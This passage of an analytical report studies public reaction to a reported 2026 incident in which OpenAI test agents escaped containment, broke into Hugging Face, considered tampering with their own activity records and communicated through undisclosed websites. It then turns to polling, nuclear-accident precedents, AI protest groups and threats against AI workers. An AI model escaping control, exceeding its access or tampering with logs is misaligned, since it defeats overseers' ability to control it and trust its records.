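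*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website for a general audience, uses data from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. About 700 of the 1,206 agents in the data took part in the attack. Press reports of two escaped models are consistent with these figures, because one model can run as many agents at once. In their written reasoning, at least 20 agents considered whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn one. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own activity.

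The site describes all this as rogue AI and points out that humans who did the same would have committed several serious crimes. Other commentators went further and wrote that the agents had formed societies or even civilisations.

Sceptics blame OpenAI. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that the company failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to the outside server. He thinks journalists who write about rogue agents are repeating the industry's advertising. As an example of that advertising, he cites an OpenAI engineer who told a hacking conference that the incident was a turning point for computer security.

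Higgins is right that a secure test environment would have prevented the attack. But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why they then broke into another company, and agents that were only following instructions would have had little reason to consider tampering with the records. The two readings are more compatible than their supporters suggest, and neither absolves OpenAI. *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a legal comparison in which a human employee breaks into Hugging Face to cheat in an internal exercise. OpenAI would have been liable in that case, however carefully it had trained the employee.

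The two interpretations still support different demands. If agents can act against their instructions, people have a reason to want a halt to the development of more powerful models. If the problem was a badly built test environment, people might be satisfied with stricter testing rules and large fines.

Later findings made the incident look larger but did not settle the argument. Reuters reported that the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, and a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. METR had published its investigation on 26 August, but Higgins notes that the investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how badly security was damaged, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. He also says that METR based its report on a timeline supplied by OpenAI.

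### The response of AI workers and politicians

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies reacted quickly, signing an open letter in July that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg.

On 24 July the Russian news agency APN reported that American legislators from both parties had prepared a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to switch off or restrict AI models that had escaped control. The conditions for such an order included at least ten deaths, more than $100 million in economic damage, or an attempt by a model to conceal its shutdown mechanisms. The Hugging Face incident may have drawn attention to the bill, but legislators had probably begun drafting it earlier, since news of the incident was only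 days old. The imagined blackout would easily meet the conditions for deaths and damage.

The largest burst of attention came in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that drew more than 100 million views, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In February, a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who had also just left Anthropic, received about one million views in its first 48 hours. Three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly supported Coxon's account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

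One person can see a post several times, so a hundred million views can come from fewer than a hundred million people. Many viewers also live outside the United States, and a view doesn't show that the person read the post or believed it.

Politicians in both main American parties responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. According to Higgins, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wrote that the Hugging Face agents had chosen a leader and used kamikaze agents. Higgins considers this far from what happened.

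Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). President Trump opposed it.

Cruz and Sanders were both alarmed but still wanted very different policies. After a disaster, politicians could likewise condemn the same company in the same week and then spend months arguing about what to do.

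### The same questions before and after

Americans' expectations of AI changed little, judging by a question that Quinnipiac University asked both before and after these events. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the poll released on 30 September, after the incident and Coxon's resignation, 53% did. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times.

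The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. That range rules out anything like the 22-point jump in British opposition to nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not a small increase. The share of people giving the same answer had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before the incident.

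Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys in February–March and June–July. The later one ended on 19 July, before OpenAI's announcement, so the series cannot serve as a second test. It does provide a recent baseline and show how opinion was changing without the incident. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) notes that people's broader views of AI stayed stable.

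The two Annenberg surveys shared 1,241 respondents, so they also show whether individuals changed their answers. Answers about AI's effect on the country correlated 0.64 between surveys, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Some of the inconsistency surely comes from careless answering, but it also suggests that many people have no firm opinion. Renn expected uncommitted people to change their views most after the nuclear accidents.

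YouGov's results seem to contradict Quinnipiac's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a large rise in this worry among liberals since 2023 but none among conservatives. YouGov (2025) had already found this worry rising among Americans in general during 2025, so the incident can't explain all of the increase.

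| Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | Both before the incident |
| Same question (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | One on each side |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 | Both before OpenAI's announcement |
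| Against a local data centre (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | Both before OpenAI's announcement |
| Worried about AI ending humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | About three years apart |
| Worried about AI ending humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | About three years apart |

The YouGov and Quinnipiac results could both be right, because people can become more afraid of human extinction without expecting more harm in daily life. The share who thought AI was developing too fast was also almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll.

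The conservative figures are hard to reconcile with the focus groups, in which the Hugging Face story persuaded people who had dismissed the executives. This may be because most conservatives never heard the story. Engagious reports that most of its participants, liberal or conservative, had not heard of the incident before their sessions, which took place weeks after the news broke.

Low awareness can hide a strong effect. Suppose 30% of Americans had heard of the incident, and one in ten of them started expecting AI to do more harm than good because of it. The national figure would rise by 3 points, too little for Quinnipiac's polls to detect reliably. If everyone had heard of it and reacted at the same rate, the figure would rise by 10 points, which the polls would easily detect.

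Other polls were taken only after the incident, so they can't measure a change. Landymore describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September. About two thirds of respondents, and 60% of Trump voters, saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of the danger were a marketing stunt, so disbelief in the executives was less common than the July focus groups might suggest.

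In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65% feared significant job losses, according to NewsRadio 740 KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The Hugging Face incident may not explain the first figure, because other cyberattacks were also in the news and the figure could already have been as high in June.

### What would be different in a disaster

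The lack of deaths can't fully explain why the Hugging Face incident had so little measurable effect on opinion, though it is the most obvious reason. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths either, yet it turned many Americans against new nuclear plants.

The Three Mile Island accident threatened people while they were following the news. For several days, families in Pennsylvania did not know whether they were safe, and people elsewhere could imagine the same thing happening at their nearest plant. OpenAI's agents broke into a company that few people outside the industry knew, and the public learned about it afterwards. The imagined blackout would be much more like Three Mile Island in this respect. Even before anybody had counted the dead, millions of people would be without power and would know from their own experience that something had happened.

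Pollsters may also have asked the wrong questions to detect a reaction. After Three Mile Island, Americans' answers about whether nuclear plants were safe hardly changed, although support for building more of them fell sharply. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good measures a general judgment of AI, much as the safety question did for nuclear plants. None of the series in the table measured support for halting AI development, so that support could have risen after July without affecting these figures.

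The incident offers some evidence of how people would react in the first weeks of a disaster. AI workers organised a letter within days, politicians repeated dramatic claims before the facts were clear, and rival explanations formed while investigators were still finding new evidence. But it gives no evidence of how bereaved families would campaign, how long the public would stay angry at a company whose product had killed people, or how voters would treat a president who had resisted a slowdown a few months before 4,000 people died.

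It could also affect how people interpret the next event. People who remember several escapes that did them no harm may be slow to take another one seriously. But an AI agent escaping from a test is no longer just a film plot, as it was for many people in the focus groups. If a company testing an agent blamed foreign hackers for a blackout, reporters who remembered the Hugging Face incident would ask on the first day whether the agent had escaped.

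## Which organisations could mobilise people after an AI disaster

In the first weeks after an AI disaster, millions of people might want action on AI. An organisation can turn that wish into pressure by choosing a demand, setting a date and place for a march, and calling legislators' offices after news coverage has faded. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether protest depends more on such organisations or on how angry people are. Some of their best evidence comes from the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

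### Who joined after Three Mile Island

The sociologist Edward Walsh studied communities near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and called the accident there a "suddenly imposed grievance". Many of his colleagues believed that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so protest depends mainly on money, members and allies. Walsh reported in 1981 that antinuclear activity around Harrisburg, the nearest city, had increased sharply after the accident, which suggests that a new grievance matters too. But *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) points out that he also gave weight to earlier organising in the area, where a small group called Three Mile Island Alert had existed since 1977.

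*Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), which is about citizens' action on radioactive waste, quotes Walsh's view that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available". Frightened people can organise faster if somebody already offers them a demand and an explanation of the danger.

Most people living near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took a side on whether it should reopen after the 1979 accident, but few joined a group. Walsh and Warland (1983), in *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, found that only 5% of residents were undecided, yet 87% of opponents and 98% of supporters belonged to no group working for their side. The economist Mancur Olson had predicted that most people would leave such work to others because they would share the benefits anyway, but only about a quarter of the non-members fitted this explanation. Slightly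 more gave the most common reason, which was that they did not know of any group to join.

Some people who want AI development halted after a disaster may not join a group because they have never heard of one, and existing organisations can reach them. Suppose 60,000 adults in one city want a halt after a blackout caused by AI, and 13% of them (7,800 people) join a group, as happened around Three Mile Island. If a quarter of the other 52,200 have never heard of a group, and one in five of those would join if asked, organisations could recruit about 2,600 more people, an increase of a third. The 13% is probably too high for people far from the disaster, since Walsh and Warland studied people who lived near the reactor.

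Members of the local protest groups formed around Three Mile Island were more liberal than their neighbours, more active in politics and more likely to have opposed nuclear power before the 1979 accident. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists in four of these groups and found that those in two communities were less likely than those in the other two to have joined through existing social networks.

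Elsewhere in the United States, experienced groups could respond to the Three Mile Island accident at once. The Clamshell Alliance had campaigned against the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire since 1976, when police arrested 18 people at its first protest. A former organiser recalls in Waging Nonviolence (2024) that police made more than 1,400 arrests the following spring, and that a legal rally in 1978 drew some 18,000 people. Ten days after the accident began, a similar alliance in California held a rally of about 7,000 people in San Francisco, according to The Dickinsonian, a Pennsylvania student newspaper. The speakers spoke against a different reactor, Diablo Canyon, across the country from the accident.

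About a year later, *Prospects and Problems*, an article in the sympathetic magazine *Science for the People*, acknowledged that the movement had lost some of its vitality. The article attributed this to falling living standards, the return of war and the military draft as issues, and the time that had passed since the accident.

### Disasters with and without advocates

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change what Congress discusses and others hardly do. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. Hurricanes did enormous damage, but few organised groups were demanding better protection from them, so the hearings dealt mostly with relief. A community of scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings.

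Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, with organised advocates on both sides, when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Environmental groups used pictures of oily birds and beaches, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland concluded that a focusing event changes the agenda most where advocates are ready to use it. His comparison can't fully separate the effect of advocates from other differences between hazards, because groups also tend to form around problems many people already care about.

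Politically, AI looks more like oil than hurricanes, because it has campaigners, a well-funded industry and bills already before Congress. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people who want to influence AI policy should start shaping the media before an incident, perhaps by releasing realistic fiction. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

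### Four countries after Chernobyl

Chernobyl allowed a better test, because one accident frightened several countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the antinuclear protests reported by a national newspaper in each of four countries. In West Germany protest surged, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France the number of protests rose slightly, but hardly more people took part. The level of protest in the Netherlands did not change.

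West Germany received about four times as much fallout as France, which could explain part of the difference in protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could measure the fallout reliably in the first weeks, and that some places in France recorded 400 times the normal level of radiation. Switzerland had smaller protests than West Germany despite a similar average dose, which suggests that other factors also mattered.

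When the Chernobyl accident happened, the German anti-nuclear movement was in the middle of a campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where about 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. It already had organisers, a place to protest and allies in a major party. The Dutch movement had mostly dissolved after losing a campaign in 1981. It might have revived around plans for two new reactors, but an election was approaching and the government quickly postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The Swiss government also postponed its most disputed reactor, and protest there stopped growing.

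After the imagined blackout, a president could use the same tactic by suspending approval of a few giant data centres, or a company could do so by delaying its next model. Either step would remove the protesters' most obvious target, even if it didn't make existing agents safer.

Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that people stop treating something as a problem when they see no chance of changing it. Between 1978 and 1987, opposition to nuclear power rose in most of the eight countries they compared, but it fell in France and Belgium, which had built even more nuclear capacity than they had planned. A comparison of eight countries can't show whether opinion followed policy or the other way round. In Italy, opinion had turned against nuclear power by 1987, three years before the last reactors closed. Still, if the public comes to believe that nobody can stop AI, people who fear it might resign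 themselves to it instead of protesting.

### Groups that campaign on advanced AI

The main AI groups differ in what they demand and in what they are willing to do to get it.

| Group | Demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Halt work on artificial general intelligence until effective regulation exists | Leaflets, talks, legal protests, lobbying |
| Stop AI | Ban superintelligence permanently | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
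| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence and regulate other powerful AI | Meetings with legislators, online campaigns |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters, lobbying, polls |
| Encode | Make AI companies follow safety rules | Helping to write state laws and lobbying for them |

PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (2026) describes an astrophysics student in England who put her degree on hold to work on preventing human extinction. She helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

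Street protests against AI companies have been small. PauseAI brought dozens of people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. In early 2026, OpenAI took over military work that Anthropic had lost in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes only "a small throng" of protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters. They chanted about military robots and surveillance, and none of the chants Platformer reports mentioned human extinction.

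Groups that do not rely on crowds have achieved more. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence collected more than 100,000 signatures within weeks of its publication in October 2025. Signing takes a few seconds, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many people would march, but organisers could use the list to contact people the day after a disaster.

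The groups would also compete over how the public interpreted the disaster. Most of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose mandatory standards over a ban, so Encode's demands are closer than PauseAI's to what people already want. PauseAI would have to persuade them that standards were not enough.

### Neighbours of data centres

The largest organised opposition to the AI industry is local and mostly directed at data centres. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early count, found at least 142 groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reported 396 active groups by the end of 2025, and three months later Data Center Watch counted 833 in 49 states.

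Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in 14 states altogether, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

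Delays made up $46 billion of the $64 billion in the early count, and a delayed project may still go ahead. The number of groups also doesn't show how many members they have. Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026* (2026) explains that Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, so the figures do not come from campaigners. But Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, and a dramatic trend probably helps sales.

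The early count lists the usual complaints as electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One resident quoted in Fortune objected that consumers, not developers, pay for improvements to the local network. These complaints concern a particular place, which helps explain why the movement grew so quickly. Opponents of a proposed data centre can attend a public hearing, where they may already know one another, and the council can refuse permission, whereas people worried about an escaped agent have no such hearing to attend.

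The same complaints limit what the movement would do after a disaster. A developer could satisfy many residents by paying for new power lines, installing quieter fans or building in another county, but none of that would make an AI agent safer. However, the agent in the imagined disaster spread through rented cloud computers, which sit in data centres. Local groups would therefore have a new argument for their next hearing, which might attract people who had never cared about fan noise. These groups can also win votes, as the ballot measures of November 2026 showed.

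### Unions, artists, parents and churches

Other organisations have far more members than any AI group, but they want different things from AI companies.

Unions disagree about AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts. Construction unions have generally supported data centres because their members build them. Guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike in 2026, but their dispute was over pay, and they would lose their jobs if the companies closed. Technology workers have also organised on political questions. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, groups including the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice issued an open letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

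Artists mostly want control over their work or payment for it, and a company can offer them a licence fee. Parents whose children died after long conversations with chatbots testified to the US Senate in September 2025, and have mainly asked for protection for minors. Churches may be the most useful allies in an emergency. They bring people together every week, often in towns where no AI group has ever met, and many would be running shelters and funerals after a blackout. An adviser to the Vatican and several evangelical leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, as did the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice.

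The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s shows that a mixture of organisations can mobilise large numbers of people. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand simple enough for churches, unions and city councils to support. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution the next year, but the arms build-up continued and the campaign soon shrank. A demand to stop training more powerful AI models would be about as simple, but it would still divide supporters who fear extinction from those who fear for their wages. Some critics of AI companies, such as Higgins, also regard talk of rogue agents as advertising for the industry.

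A coalition would agree more easily on an independent investigation, access to the company's logs and compensation for the victims. Bereaved families might lead it, since their concerns would be harder to dismiss as science fiction. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and four years later Congress pushed the states to raise the drinking age to 21. That is fast for a new organisation, but after most nuclear accidents the shift in public opinion faded sooner.

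### Do radicals help moderates?

Disruptive protests, such as blocking doors, may make moderate activists look reasonable, or they may discredit the whole movement. Researchers call this the radical flank effect, and there is evidence for both outcomes.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical demands alone had no such effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed 1,415 British people around the time Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, more strongly.

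But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that used them. Violence seems riskier still. Omar Wasow's study of American protests in the 1960s estimated that violent protests moved nearby white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats, who were more sympathetic to civil rights.

The helpful effect depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but probably few Americans could explain the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI. In November 2025 Stop AI warned AI companies that one of its associates had disappeared and might be dangerous, though it knew of no specific threat. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that PauseAI's American organisation publicly condemned violence. After a disaster, reporters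 would be looking for angry people to film, so moderate groups might have to repeat that message every week.

Arguments over tactics can also break up a group. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey, 1986) describes how the Clamshell Alliance became nationally known in 1977 for nonviolent disobedience and decisions by consensus, and then split over both. The group's egalitarian identity shaped both its first tactics and its later attempts to change them. A group like PauseAI could split in the same way if thousands of furious new members joined within a month.

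### How companies watch their opponents

AI companies have responded with lobbying and campaign money, and also with security. At Anthropic, the security work extends to watching protests.

Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, used Anthropic's own statements in September 2026 to describe how the company treats activism as a security concern. In a 2025 podcast, the manager of Anthropic's security operations centre recalled an executive's visit to a large city where protesters had planned a demonstration. About an hour before it began, Samdesk, a firm that sells risk alerts, warned the company that the protesters had brought it forward. Anthropic changed the executive's route and used a service entrance at the hotel. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats, and listed "activism" alongside terrorism, crime and foreign states that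 target AI companies.

Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", to notice early if somebody becomes more dangerous. It was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. In one case it reported a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking, and police did not charge him. Anthropic did not show the police the messages, citing its policy.

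"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term for this approach, but a security manager at the company did describe a goal of "predictive and preventative" work. Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw's questions, but *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026) reports that it rejects the allegations. The published evidence shows that the company followed at least one planned protest and wanted staff to assess activism as a possible threat, but not that it kept files on peaceful campaigners or interfered with their work.

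The company has reasons for concern. In April 2026, five days after an attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house, a man slipped into its lobby and told a guard that somebody was going to kill an executive, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*. A company may also have to pay if it stays silent and a crime follows, according to the law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. He expects companies to report more innocent people as public hatred of the companies grows.

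A disaster would increase both threats and the number of peaceful protesters, and security staff would have trouble telling them apart. Governments might also treat AI facilities as critical infrastructure, as some advocacy groups have urged. After the 2016 protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, several US states raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and similar sites. Comparable laws for data centres would mostly affect groups that use blockades, such as Stop AI. They would affect residents who speak at council hearings less, provided that companies and police could distinguish these residents from people who blockade sites.

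## Threats and stigma against people who work in a blamed industry

After earlier disasters, both executives and ordinary employees faced hostility. Most of it was milder than the rare attacks on executives that security staff at AI companies mainly plan for. The best surveys of this hostility cover workers at the Fukushima nuclear plants and scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19.

### Fukushima's plant workers

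The psychiatrist Jun Shigemura and colleagues surveyed TEPCO employees at two nuclear plants two to three months after the Fukushima accident. Three reactors had melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, while workers at Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south, had prevented a meltdown at their damaged plant. In the first results, published in 2012, somewhat more than a tenth of about 1,500 workers said they had experienced discrimination or slurs. The odds of serious psychological distress were at least about twice as high for these workers as for the others.

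The public criticised workers from both plants because of how TEPCO had managed the disaster, according to *Associations between Disaster Exposures, Peritraumatic Distress, and Posttraumatic Stress Responses*, a later analysis of 831 Daiichi and 580 Daini employees. Daini workers faced this criticism even though they had saved their plant. Workers who had been one standard deviation more distressed during the disaster had trauma symptoms about two thirds of a standard deviation worse. Discrimination was independently linked with the symptoms, but much more weakly, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

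About 80% of the workers responded, which is high for a survey of people in a crisis. But the survey left out anyone who had already quit, and a distressed person may remember more slights or take more remarks as slurs. Many respondents had also lost homes or fled the tsunami, so discrimination was only one of several things that could have made them ill.

The effects of discrimination may have lasted for years. *A scoping review on the mental health of disaster responders* describes research in which more than 40% of employees at the two plants had signs of insomnia within three years of the disaster. Those who had experienced discrimination or harassment had more trouble with falling asleep, waking in the night and waking too early, and these links persisted.

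Workers at Three Mile Island recovered faster than those at Fukushima. They were distressed soon after the accident, but later studies in the first four years found no difference between them and workers at a comparison plant, according to *The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures*. They had not lost their homes, though, so this comparison can't isolate how much of the psychological harm in Japan came from public hostility.

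### Why ordinary employees share the blame

People often hold a whole group responsible for what a few members did. Brian Lickel, Toni Schmader and David Hamilton studied this in 2003 by asking people who, besides the gunmen, was to blame for the Columbine High School shooting. Participants put more blame on groups connected to the gunmen, such as their parents, if they saw the group as close-knit and thought it had encouraged the gunmen or failed to stop them. By that reasoning, a small AI laboratory whose employees talk about a shared mission would attract more collective blame than a large electricity company.

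In March 2009, six months after the American government rescued the insurer AIG, the company paid $165 million in bonuses to the unit whose trades had nearly bankrupted it. Employees received death threats, and AIG advised them not to wear its logo. Protesters took a bus tour of executives' homes in Connecticut. Jake DeSantis, who worked in the unit, wrote in a public resignation letter that he had played no part in the disastrous trades and that most of the people responsible had already left. Reporters covered AIG because the anger there was extreme, so the case is weak evidence of how often other finance workers faced hostility.

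An employer's bad reputation can also hurt people in their next job. Boris Groysberg, Eric Lin and George Serafeim found that executives who had once worked for a company involved in a scandal earned nearly 4% less than their peers, even if they had nothing to do with it. That is a small difference, and AI engineers with rare skills might not earn any less.

Blame can be more dangerous when it falls on one person. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. Peter Nielsen, the air traffic controller on duty, was handling the traffic alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system. Twenty months later Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died in the collision, went to Nielsen's home in Switzerland and stabbed him to death. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company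 over the collision. The engineer named on the test that led to the imagined blackout could be in similar danger, even if many managers had approved it.

### Threats to COVID-19 scientists

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. HR Career's *Scientists report COVID backlash* reports that 81% had received at least occasional personal attacks. CTV's *COVID-19 scientists faced death threats, threats of violence* reports that 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats. Six people, or about 2%, reported being physically attacked.

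These figures probably overstate the danger to COVID-19 researchers in general. *Nature* sought out people who had appeared in the media, and scientists with a bad experience had more reason to reply. About three quarters of its respondents lived in the United States, Britain or Germany. Cathleen O'Grady's survey for *Science* went to researchers who had published on COVID-19, whether or not they had spoken to reporters. Of the 510 who answered, 38% reported at least one kind of attack, though only about one in twenty of those invited replied.

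Scientists had also faced harassment before the pandemic. HR Career also describes a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in which 51% of respondents said they had experienced at least one kind of harassment during their careers. The two surveys cover very different lengths of time, so comparing them can't show how much the pandemic increased harassment.

Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021) reports that 85% of the scientists in *Nature*'s survey called their dealings with the media always or mostly positive, although more than 40% had suffered emotional or psychological distress. Those who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again.

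Violence can come long after a crisis. In August 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, a gunman fired hundreds of shots at the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. Investigators said he blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health. He killed David Rose, a police officer who had come to stop him.

### Attacks and threats against AI workers

AI companies have already had security scares, even without an AI disaster. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). The company also told them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo, much as AIG had done.

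On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

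Federal officials allege that the man charged in the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document. The document allegedly described a plan to kill Altman, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to name other AI chief executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The federal charges include attempting to destroy property with explosives (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026).

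Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and attempted arson charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had tested the evidence at that stage.

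According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), police also considered whether he had an accomplice and were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. That call is very weak evidence that he had help.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's home. Nolan notes that it was unclear whether Altman was the target. According to The Currency, the man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby later that week carried an envelope marked with an executive's name and said he had come to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence.

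Some alleged threats covered everyone at a company. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told police that the user who had told Claude about buying a rifle "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". He later said his comment about the rifle was a joke.

People outside the AI companies have also been targets. On 7 April somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt. No one had been arrested when The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) described the attack.

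In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, as an AI summit was opening in the city. They also damaged a nearby building used by an AI company, and graffiti at the scene called on people to "burn the data centers". Police suspected about ten people. CityNews' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports one arrest, and *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Mila was attacked even though its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could destroy humanity.

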